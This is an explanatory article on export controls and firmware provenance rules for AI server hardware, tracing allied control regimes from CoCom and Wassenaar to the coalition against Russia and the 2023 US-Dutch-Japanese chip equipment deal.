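# Allied export restrictions and firmware provenance rules for AI data-centre hardware

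## AI servers, their firmware and the law of exports

Export controls on AI data-centre hardware are laws that let a government ban, or require a licence for, foreign sales of the chips, memory, servers and network parts that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States has applied such controls to China on a large scale since October 2022, and has pressed other governments, including Japan and the Netherlands, to adopt their own. Firmware provenance rules apply to buying the same machines. Firmware is the code stored inside a device that starts it and controls its hardware, below the operating system. Its provenance is the checkable record of who wrote, built, signed and changed it, and where. A government that distrusts another country's suppliers may demand that record before it allows a server into its data centres.

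No single country makes an AI server, which complicates both export restrictions and firmware provenance rules. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) cites an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the finished product reaches a customer. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's technological development without the allies that produce memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

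### Inside an AI server

An accelerator is a chip, often a graphics processor, that carries out a huge number of multiplications in parallel. American companies design most of the accelerators sold outside China. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) ranks Nvidia as the largest buyer of the memory that accelerators need and Google as the fastest-growing one. This is fairly good, though indirect, evidence of whose designs the factories are making. Most of those factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan. They depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the latest generation. Japanese and American firms make much of the other equipment in a chip plant.

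High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked in layers and placed beside the accelerator, so that data reaches the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. South Korean firms dominate the market. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix held 50 per cent of it in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent (figures are rounded). The Chinese memory maker CXMT does not appear in the HBM ranking, but its share of the wider market for DRAM, ordinary working memory, had risen to 10 per cent from 4 per cent a year earlier.

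An ordinary processor runs the operating system and feeds work to the accelerators. The main designers of these processors are Intel and AMD, both American. Nvidia also sells its own, based on an architecture from the British company Arm.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board that lets operators run the machine remotely. Aspeed, a Taiwanese company, had 70 per cent of the world market, the Taipei Times reported in 2024. AI has raised demand for these chips. Liu reported in *Nuvoton BMC demand grows as per-rack chip count rises to 120* that Nuvoton, a Taiwanese rival, now sees racks that need 120 of them.

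The network card connects the server to other servers. Nvidia, Broadcom and Intel are among the big suppliers, and Nvidia's line descends from Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020. If the cable is optical, the card plugs into a transceiver, a small module that turns electrical signals into laser pulses and back. One cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026).

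The dependence runs the other way for transceivers. Counterpoint Research estimates in *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) that Chinese manufacturers supply roughly two-thirds of the world's units and take about 60 per cent of the revenue. Zhongji Innolight alone has about 27 per cent of revenue, ahead of the American firm Coherent at 17 per cent. But Innolight and its competitor Eoptolink buy their signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell in the United States, and their lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Final assembly often happens in Thailand.

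### What firmware does and who writes it

Nearly every part just described runs its own code. The US Department of Commerce's *Assessment of the Critical Supply* (2022) defines firmware as programs and data embedded in hardware, typically in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. When a technician plugs in a server, the BMC starts first and stays on as long as the machine has power. The processor's start-up firmware then prepares the memory and attached devices and passes control to the operating system. This firmware is still widely called the BIOS, although a newer standard named UEFI has largely replaced BIOS.

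The other parts load their own code along the way. An accelerator's firmware sets its clock speed and power limits and starts the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which runs little or no code. A network card may have its own processor, memory and operating system. *Module Firmware*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, says this makes the card an easy way in for attackers. Transceivers also have firmware, and Arista, an American maker of network switches, documents a way to update it without removing the module, on some models without interrupting traffic.

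The Department of Commerce describes a chain of four groups that produce a processor's start-up code. Chip designers such as Intel and AMD publish reference code, as does an open-source project called TianoCore. Specialist vendors turn it into a product: American Megatrends (AMI) and Phoenix in the United States, and Insyde in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese (Foxconn, Wiwynn, Compal, Quanta), adapt that product to a particular board. Finally, the company that puts its brand on the machine, such as Dell, HP or the Hong Kong-based Lenovo, may change the code again. A buyer therefore learns little about the code's origin from the brand, and the department found that the hand-offs can leave it unclear who is responsible for the firmware's integrity and who must provide the customer with updates.

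BMC firmware follows a similar path, although some server makers write their own. Supermicro's *Firmware Engineer* job advert describes a role developing both the company's traditional BMC code and OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, for its GPU servers. Many others license AMI's MegaRAC. Its users include Nvidia, AMD, Supermicro and Huawei, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*. Code from one American supplier therefore runs in servers from both Nvidia, America's leading AI chip company, and Huawei, the Chinese company that Washington has restricted most prominently.

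The flaw in that headline also shows how firmware updates reach servers. It had the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and could give a remote attacker full control of a server. AMI wrote a fix, but each server maker has to build AMI's fixes into updates for its own models and then persuade customers to install them. A notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council listed ASUS, Lenovo, HPE and ASRock among the affected vendors but recorded updates from only HPE and Lenovo. Some other devices receive a single firmware update in their lifetime and some never get one, and customers often cannot find out whether they are running the latest version.

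### Why a change can stay hidden

An operating system starts after the firmware and relies largely on it for information about the machine, so someone who has altered the firmware can alter that information. Security software has the same weakness because it runs on top of the operating system. Wiping the disk does not remove malicious code stored in a chip on the board. The Department of Commerce cites MosaicRegressor, a spying tool that attackers planted in UEFI firmware using components that had leaked in 2015. Such implants are almost impossible to remove without rewriting the motherboard's firmware.

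The BMC is an even harder case because the operating system does not run it, and it keeps working when the server is shut down. In 2023 the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance on protecting BMCs. The guidance, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, describes BMC firmware as highly privileged, outside the operating system's controls and with access to all the server's resources. NSA (2023) warned that an intruder there could switch off the server's other start-up protections, tamper with data on attached disks and spread malicious code across the network.

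Firmware can be compromised, but how often this happens is much less certain. In a 2021 survey of more than 1,000 security professionals, 80 per cent of enterprises reported at least one firmware compromise in the previous two years. Microsoft, which sells protection against such attacks, commissioned the survey, and the figure reflects what respondents believed had happened to them. A fifth of the decision-makers also admitted that nobody monitored their firmware data, so their counts are unreliable and could be too high or too low.

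Most buyers do not look. Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, observe that most organisations' security processes consider only the visible state of a device and take its history on trust. The guide separates two properties that people tend to run together. A device has integrity if it is genuine and every change to it was authorised and expected. Provenance is its full history, from creation to ownership. A server can pass on integrity and still fail a provenance rule: its firmware may be exactly what the maker shipped, while the maker's engineers wrote it in a country the buyer's government distrusts. (Methods of checking firmware come later, in "How the origin of server firmware is checked".)

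### Four forms of export control

A government that wants to keep hardware from a rival must decide what triggers the restriction. Allen and Goldston distinguish four triggers in US practice.

A list-based control applies to the item being exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports (goods with both civilian and military uses), keeps the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code and a technical description. In October 2022 it added four entries for high-performance chips and related equipment and software. An end-user control applies to the customer. The main one is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutions and people that exporters need a licence to supply with specified items. It includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the chip-equipment maker Naura.

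An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for. Even an ordinary pump may need a licence if it is going to a plant that makes advanced chips. BIS's 2022 definition of advanced chips, since revised, included logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. A services control restricts what people do. Under the US Persons Rule, an American engineer needs a licence to support advanced chip production in China even if none of the plant's tools are American. A servicing control combines limits on services with ordinary limits on goods and code, and covers repairs, spare parts and software updates for equipment already delivered.

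Each form of control tends to fail in its own way. For years the United States blocked sales of top chips to customers with explicit ties to the Chinese military but allowed sales of the same chips to commercial buyers in China, and shell companies bought them on the military's behalf. In response, the 2022 rules covered the whole country. Designers can get around a list by making a chip that falls just below its threshold, as Nvidia did. The strictness of a licence requirement depends on the officials who apply it. BIS has reviewed many applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice turns the requirement into a ban. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan did not plan to do the same for its own controls on chipmaking equipment.

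### Reaching goods made abroad

These controls would matter little if a company could escape them by moving its factory. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms shifted production to subsidiaries inside South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Japan had no legal means of applying its controls to that production, but the United States has two ways to apply its own controls abroad.

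The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS brought the rule's several versions together in a February 2022 notice in the Federal Register (2022). Broadly, the rule applies when an item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant or major piece of equipment that is itself such a product, and the item is going to a country or company that the rule covers. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes on American machines can therefore need a US licence if BIS has marked the customer for this treatment on the Entity List, even if the chip never enters the United States.

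The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product from US export law if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for a few under embargo, such as North Korea. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, American content is controlled only if it would itself need a licence or a special exception to go to the final destination, and the maker counts it at fair market value.

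Suppose a Malaysian company builds a network switch and sells it for $100,000. The switch contains $40,000 worth of American parts, but only $22,000 worth would need a licence for export to the customer's country.

Controlled share = $22,000 ÷ $100,000 = 22 per cent

Controlled American parts account for $22,000 of the switch's $100,000 price, or 22 per cent. That is under 25 per cent, so the rule exempts the switch, even though all its American parts together make up 40 per cent of its value. If the company adds $6,000 of controlled American chips and raises the price by the same amount, the share rises to $28,000 ÷ $106,000, or about 26.4 per cent, and the whole switch comes under US law. The original version would already have exceeded the lower limit for North Korea.

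The FDPR can still apply to a product that passes the de minimis test, including the 22 per cent switch. For some goods, the permitted share of US content is zero. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* sets that limit for foreign-made computers above a certain performance level that contain controlled American chips other than memory and are going to a group of countries that includes China. In December 2024 BIS also claimed authority over specified foreign-made chipmaking machines with any amount of US-origin circuitry. Since a chip made on American machines counts as US-origin under that rule, Allen and Goldston conclude that the rule covers effectively all chips on earth.

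No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR. The section on the 2023 chip equipment deal covers what allies can do under their own laws.

### Two aims that meet in firmware

Export restrictions keep hardware from a rival, and provenance rules keep a rival's code out of one's own hardware. The two call for different evidence, though politicians often describe both as "securing the AI supply chain". A licensing officer needs to know where a server is going, who will use it and how much of it is American, while an official applying a provenance rule needs to know where the server's code came from and whose hands it has passed through.

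Optical transceivers show how differently import and export restrictions can work. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models, and Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16 per cent on the news, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. Much of the harm from a ban would fall on American cloud companies, because Counterpoint Research does not expect Western suppliers to be able to replace the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months. An export control, such as a licence requirement for the Broadcom and Marvell chips used in the transceivers, would hurt the same American customers by restricting the supply of parts to Chinese manufacturers.

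Firmware falls under both export restrictions and provenance rules because it is an exported item and a possible threat. US export law covers software as well as goods. BIS's December 2024 rule added controls on HBM and clarified the controls on certain software keys that allow the use of items such as software tools. A BMC update that an American company sends to a server maker in China can therefore be an export that needs a licence. If the Chinese company modifies that code and ships it back inside a server, the code becomes a possible security threat to the American buyer.

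As of December 2026, the allies have no joint rules on firmware provenance. The long-standing multilateral agreements on dual-use trade govern exports, and the NIST guide is voluntary US guidance. Data-centre operators in Virginia, Osaka and Rotterdam can buy the same server and have no common obligation to find out who wrote its firmware.

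## Earlier export control regimes: CoCom, Wassenaar and the coalition against Russia

Allied governments have restricted exports together since 1949, under three different arrangements. In CoCom, the Cold War committee, any member could block another's sale to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, produces common lists of goods but lets each government decide whether to allow its own country's sales. The coalition that formed against Russia in 2022 has no treaty and works through its members' own laws.

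### CoCom and the veto over sales

The United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined soon afterwards, and by 1991 CoCom had 17 members. Their delegates met secretly in Paris. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" that governments expected one another to keep but had no legal duty to follow.

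CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with possible military uses. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes how they worked. Members proposed items, which were listed if no member objected. A member that wanted to sell the most sensitive industrial goods to the Soviet Union had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could block the sale. Members could approve sales of less sensitive goods themselves.

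At first, CoCom members complied because they badly needed American aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, Congress denied aid to any country that let strategic goods through to the communist bloc. By the 1980s, Europe and Japan had their own advanced manufacturers and wanted a shorter list of controlled goods. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, recounts that they suspected Washington of defining the listed products to cover European and Japanese exports but not American ones.

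Enforcement was weak throughout. CoCom had a secretariat of about a dozen people and no power to punish a member. Each government policed its own exporters, some with very few staff. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

A CoCom member that ignored the rules could gain an advantage over those that followed them. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and took the request to CoCom. French firms had been exporting such presses without CoCom's approval, but France would not admit it, so CoCom had no acknowledged French sales to consider and rejected the American request. Wrubel writes that the United States overlooked evasions by its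 allies for years because it feared that pressure would break up the committee.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

That tolerance ended in 1987 over a set of machine tools. The Soviet Union had learned from a spy ring led by an American, John Walker, that the US Navy could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers, and it needed machines that could cut smoother blades. In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary just over half owned by Toshiba.

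A large milling machine is of little use without a numerical controller, the computer that turns a design into movements of the cutting tool. The Japanese firms went for controllers to the trading arm of Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. The parties signed five contracts in 1981. In one, C. Itoh, Toshiba Machine's usual export broker, agreed to deliver four milling machines with five years of service and spare parts. In a second, Kongsberg agreed to supply Tekmashimport with an NC-2000 controller and its own service agreement. In a third, it agreed to provide Toshiba Machine with controllers for installation in the machines before they left Japan. The last two covered finder's fees to Wako Koeki. Kongsberg also supplied software for designing and making propellers.

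King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the four machines, which cost $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across by moving along nine axes at once. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told MITI, Japan's trade ministry, that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for simpler machinery, and labelled them as spare parts.

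Both ministries granted licences, each dealing only with its own country's part of the system. MITI's inspectors did not question the application or notice that the machine shipped was a different model from the one on the permit. Japanese and Norwegian engineers then travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install the machines in a shipyard. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four more, this time with five axes, and described them as drilling machines.

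Accounts conflict on how the allies found out. In one version, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail the companies and wrote to CoCom when they did not pay. Pentagon officials maintained that they had pieced it together from a series of clues. The harm is even harder to establish. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be very useful. The Toshiba machines cannot account for all of the change, because Soviet designers were also making their own advances and Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain on sales to the Soviets since the early 1970s.

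CoCom could not penalise Japan or Norway, so the two governments had to punish the companies themselves. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and ended all hardware and software support for equipment already delivered. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, including supplying spare parts and servicing. These were early servicing controls, but they came more than three years after the first machines were installed. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reported in 1988.

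Members of Congress, some of whom had smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, wanted much tougher penalties. But US export law did not cover the sale, because the goods were wholly foreign. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions on the firms, fearing retaliation and damage to CoCom. American companies lobbied against a general ban on Toshiba imports, including Apple, which had no other supplier for one of its printers. The 1988 trade act barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and let the US government penalise foreign firms for future breaches of CoCom controls.

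Bown warns that the more such penalties hurt an ally's companies, the less willing that ally will be to add new products to the common list. The argument is plausible, but the Cold War ended before anyone could test it. The affair did improve enforcement. Japan doubled the number of investigators monitoring sensitive exports and raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five. In 1988 CoCom began work on a common standard for licensing and enforcement, which members promised to meet in full by April 1991. The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, and the members disbanded CoCom in 1994.

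### Wassenaar: common lists, national decisions

Talks on a successor to CoCom had started in November 1993. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they followed a decision to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. Russia therefore joined the new body, which took its name from the Dutch town of Wassenaar and adopted its founding text in July 1996.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), members agree by consensus on a munitions list and a list of dual-use goods, and promise to control everything on both. Each government decides for itself whether to allow a particular sale. If Germany refuses a licence for a sensitive machine tool and notifies the other members, Italy may still approve an essentially identical sale to the same buyer, but must inform the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. This duty lapses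 three years after Germany's refusal.

A single member can therefore keep an item off the list but cannot stop another member's sale. The Wassenaar text contains no penalty for a government that licenses recklessly or fails to control a listed item. Members also may not aim the arrangement at "any state or group of states", so they cannot use it to write controls specifically for China.

The consensus rule has become a larger problem since Russia invaded Ukraine. Both countries are among the 42 members, and because every decision needs consensus, expelling Russia would presumably require Russia's own agreement. Adding items was already slow before the invasion. Allen and Goldston note that members can usually do so only once a year, and that a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable conditions.

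The Wassenaar Arrangement still updates its control lists, but only to a limited extent. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. It mentions no change to the entries for chips or computers. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that a Russian veto had blocked several additions to the lists.

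### The trouble with controlling code

Wassenaar's members have also written export rules for software, and their first attempt went badly. After the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments had been using Western surveillance tools against dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to add "intrusion software" to the controls. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), the definition covered software that was designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracted data or altered a program's normal path to make it carry out instructions from outside.

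The controls applied to products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and to technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. The drafters were targeting the toolkits that companies sold to police and intelligence agencies, but defenders use many of the same techniques. Security companies objected that some legitimate protection products also hook into a system and modify its code. Researchers who find a flaw often write a working attack to prove it exists, and the 2013 wording on technology could require a licence before they sent the details to a foreign software maker.

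The United States made matters worse with its own draft rule in 2015. BIS proposed requiring licences for commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses by attacking their own systems, with no exception for security research. It withdrew the proposal after receiving many hostile comments. In 2016, American negotiators tried to narrow the Wassenaar text but failed to persuade the other 40 members.

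They succeeded in December 2017. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part in the talks as a technical expert, explained what had been at stake in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. Under the old wording, she wrote, paperwork could have held up the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm for days or weeks. The amendment made three main changes:

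- The control on software now applied to products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of the looser wording about operating or communicating with it.
- Technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident no longer needed a licence.
- Software that carries out updates authorised by a system's owner or operator was exempt.

Moussouris had an obvious interest in presenting the result as a success. Hinck was more cautious because the broad definition of intrusion software remained and it was unclear how far the exemptions would protect other legitimate security tools.

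The United States took several more years to put the controls into its own law. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explains that, under the US version, an unpublished piece of attack code is generally not a controlled "cybersecurity item", but a platform for commanding or delivering such code is. A licence exception allows many exports, depending on the destination and the customer. For example, a bank in most countries can receive the tools, while a government agency in a country on certain US lists generally cannot. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

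A maintenance engineer and an attacker may take the same technical steps to replace the firmware on a server's BMC, so a rule that describes only those steps will cover both. The 2017 amendment avoids this by making the rule depend on whether the owner agreed. That test works for surveillance, where the owner is the victim, but not for a servicing control on AI servers, where the owner may be the company the government wants to keep from getting an update. A workable rule would have to name the forbidden customers and leave room for urgent security fixes.

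### The coalition against Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the allies limited high-tech exports to Russia without waiting for Wassenaar. Bown counts the United States and 37 other governments: the 27 EU states, Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. Taiwan joined later.

Each government in the coalition against Russia set controls under its own export or sanctions law and consulted the others to keep them broadly aligned. The United States also extended its foreign direct product rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia and, as an incentive, exempted exporters in countries that adopted substantially similar controls. A Japanese company, for example, could apply to its own government without also applying to the United States. A government that dropped its controls risked losing the exemption,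 which would put its exporters back under the US licence requirement. This gave the United States, but no other member, a stronger hold over the coalition than CoCom or Wassenaar had over their members.

The coalition's most practical product was the Common High Priority List. The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain drew it up largely from parts Ukraine recovered from Russian weapons, and by February 2024 it had 50 entries. The top tier covers four categories of integrated circuit, and the second tier includes network switches and routers. The list uses international customs codes, which appear on ordinary shipping paperwork, whereas banks and customs officers in third countries often do not understand export control codes.

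Because customs agencies publish trade figures by those codes, analysts could follow the goods. Direct sales from coalition countries to Russia fell sharply, while exports of many of the same goods rose to Russia's neighbours, including Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also became important routes into Russia. These figures cannot prove that a particular chip was diverted, and one customs code may cover both an advanced processor and a cheap part for a washing machine. Still, a sudden jump in chip exports to a small economy with little electronics industry is hard to explain by local demand. The controls made it slower and more expensive for Russia to obtain supplies, but did not cut them off.

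The coalition probably formed so quickly because the invasion was public and joining cost little. Governments did not need secret intelligence to convince voters, and Russia was a minor customer for the allies' chipmakers, while China is a far bigger one. In January 2023 Bown described Dutch and Japanese agreement to the American chip controls on China as elusive, although both governments adopted controls on chipmaking equipment later that year. Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, argues in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) that differing economic interests and legal constraints still hold back joint G7 action.

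A coalition that depends on national decisions can also weaken when one government changes its policy. SIPRI found that Western states' arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated during 2025 because US policy changed. Those embargoes cover weapons, so the finding does not show that chip controls weakened in the same way, but the same governments would have to coordinate both.

### Plurilateral controls and the 2024 exception

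Plurilateral controls, which a group of countries adopts outside any universal or consensus body, have since spread beyond Russia. At a US–EU Trade and Technology Council meeting in January 2024, officials discussed either excluding Russia from Wassenaar or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The idea became known as "Wassenaar minus one".

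Governments have kept Wassenaar but worked around the veto. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls on items that members proposed and discussed there but could not agree on. Wassenaar's experts still help to settle the technical wording, and each government then puts it into force at home. Governments do not have to adopt the same controls, so exporters may face different rules until enough countries have done so.

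In September 2024 the United States began rewarding countries that adopt export controls equivalent to its own. BIS imposed licence requirements for most of the world on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment and the technology for a new type of transistor. It also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters send a covered item without a licence to a country that BIS considers to have an equivalent control on that item. BIS lists the eligible countries for each item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for chipmaking tools.

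The United States had tried a similar bargain in the 1980s with countries outside CoCom. It offered them easier licensing in stages as they adopted import certificates, controls on exports and re-exports, inspections and cooperation on enforcement. Switzerland and Finland had earned nearly all the benefits by 1990. But the National Academies judged that only four of the nine benefits had any significant value, because most of these countries could already get American licences fairly easily. CoCom's other members offered no comparable rewards, since most of them rarely restricted trade with neutral countries.

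The same limit applies to the 2024 exception, which most helps countries whose companies would otherwise wait a long time for American licences. BIS alone decides whether a foreign control is equivalent, and a country that abandons its control can lose the exception. The exception does not cover finished AI accelerators. A government can qualify without any rule on the origin of firmware, because BIS compares only export controls.

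## The 2023 chip equipment deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in restricting sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. None of the three governments published the terms. As in the coalition against Russia, each government then acted under its own law. But China was one of the affected companies' biggest customers, and the Dutch and Japanese ministers avoided naming it as the target when they announced the new rules.

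### Why Washington moved first

The Netherlands stopped licensing exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China in 2019, after the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders by showing them classified intelligence. In an October 2020 memo cited by Allen and Goldston, the Dutch defence ministry warned that further exports of advanced chip technology would increase the chance that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons.

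On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced much wider controls without its allies. BIS listed 11 types of equipment that were useful only for advanced chips and had no foreign substitute, and required a licence to sell them to anyone in China. Machines that could make both older and advanced chips needed a licence only if the plant was making advanced ones: logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, therefore lost access to both kinds of American machine at its 14-nanometre plants, but could still buy the general-purpose kind for its 28-nanometre plants. BIS was more lenient with foreign-owned plants in China, and soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean owners one-year authorisations.

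*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published in early 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two reasons why the United States imposed controls before its allies agreed to do so. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and long negotiations would have given them time to buy more. The United States also wanted to show that it would not ask its allies to bear costs it had not accepted itself.

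The United States took a risk by restricting chip equipment exports alone. CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These figures are informed guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Dutch and Japanese companies had largely stopped challenging the dominant American suppliers, because developing a rival machine could cost billions and win only a small share of the market. A large Chinese market without American competitors might have made the investment worthwhile. American firms would then have lost revenue in China and faced stronger competitors elsewhere, while the restrictions would have had little effect on Chinese chipmaking.

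The United States offered few publicly known inducements. It kept the talks secret, which mattered to governments that feared Chinese retaliation. In December 2022 it put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List, making it harder for SMEE to obtain foreign parts and compete with Dutch and Japanese firms. American officials also stressed that China used advanced chips in supercomputers for designing nuclear weapons and missiles. This was partly a legal argument, since EU law lets a member state restrict unlisted goods that may contribute to such weapons.

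Threats later became more explicit. In December 2024 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and offered a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

### What the deal covered

Some officials preferred to call the January 2023 agreement an "understanding", because the governments had not settled all the details. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to stop their companies from selling China substitutes for the American machines it could no longer buy, and to restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment. CSIS had to infer which lithography machines the agreement covered.

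Lithography machines that use shorter wavelengths of light can generally print finer patterns. EUV machines are the most advanced, followed by three types of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine. The best DUV type, argon fluoride immersion, puts a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The Wassenaar list covered machines that used a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or had a calculated minimum feature size of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, and their calculated minimum feature size was above 45 nanometres, so the list covered only EUV machines.

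The Wassenaar formula also does not account for multi-patterning, in which a chipmaker prints one layer in several passes to produce finer lines than a single exposure allows. The method adds time and cost, but it makes an immersion machine far more useful for advanced chips than its official rating suggests. The Dutch already restricted EUV, so a new deal had to cover less advanced machines to achieve much. CSIS concluded that the governments had probably set the cutoff at immersion machines, and the Dutch announcement of controls on DUV machines that March largely confirmed this.

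### Three lists that did not match

Japan announced its controls in March 2023 and enforced them from July. They covered 23 types of equipment, including machines that deposit, etch, heat and clean the layers of a chip, and tools for inspecting photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls on Semiconductor Equipment*, they also covered argon fluoride lithography machines and more advanced ones. The rules affected companies such as Nikon and Tokyo Electron, though the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, predicted little damage to their earnings.

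The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament of new controls on DUV lithography in a letter of 8 March 2023. The government issued the regulation in June and enforced it from September. Unlike the American controls, the Dutch and Japanese requirements applied to every destination, but a licensing officer could still treat a Chinese chipmaker differently from a German one based on the machine, its use, the buyer and the country.

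ASML could sell its older immersion machines without a Dutch licence until September 2024. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a 2026 article that argues for tighter controls, blames this gap for letting Chinese companies stockpile machines and use them for multi-patterning. A licence requirement can still allow sales. In October 2025, heise online's *Lithography systems* still named the Twinscan NXT:1980Di as a machine that ASML could sell to China.

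The deal also had gaps unrelated to machine specifications. In testimony to the US Senate in February 2023, Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, said it would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese plants. Americans needed a licence for such work. Wolf also said the deal would not include an equivalent of the Entity List or specific controls on supplying China's own makers of chip equipment.

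Germany was not part of the deal, although the German company Carl Zeiss makes optical parts for ASML's EUV machines. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that American officials had asked the German government to block shipments of such parts to China, and that it was reluctant. That July, Germany added some equipment to its national list, including machines for wafer inspection and dry etching.

In September 2024 Japan added some electron microscopes and technology for a new transistor design to its export controls. In January 2025 the Netherlands announced that it would require licences from April for more measuring and testing equipment, and for software that optimises advanced chip production. Japan proposed controls on 21 more items the same month. In 2026 much of the pressure for wider controls came from the US Congress, where a bill would compel allies to match American rules. The Dutch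 trade minister said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

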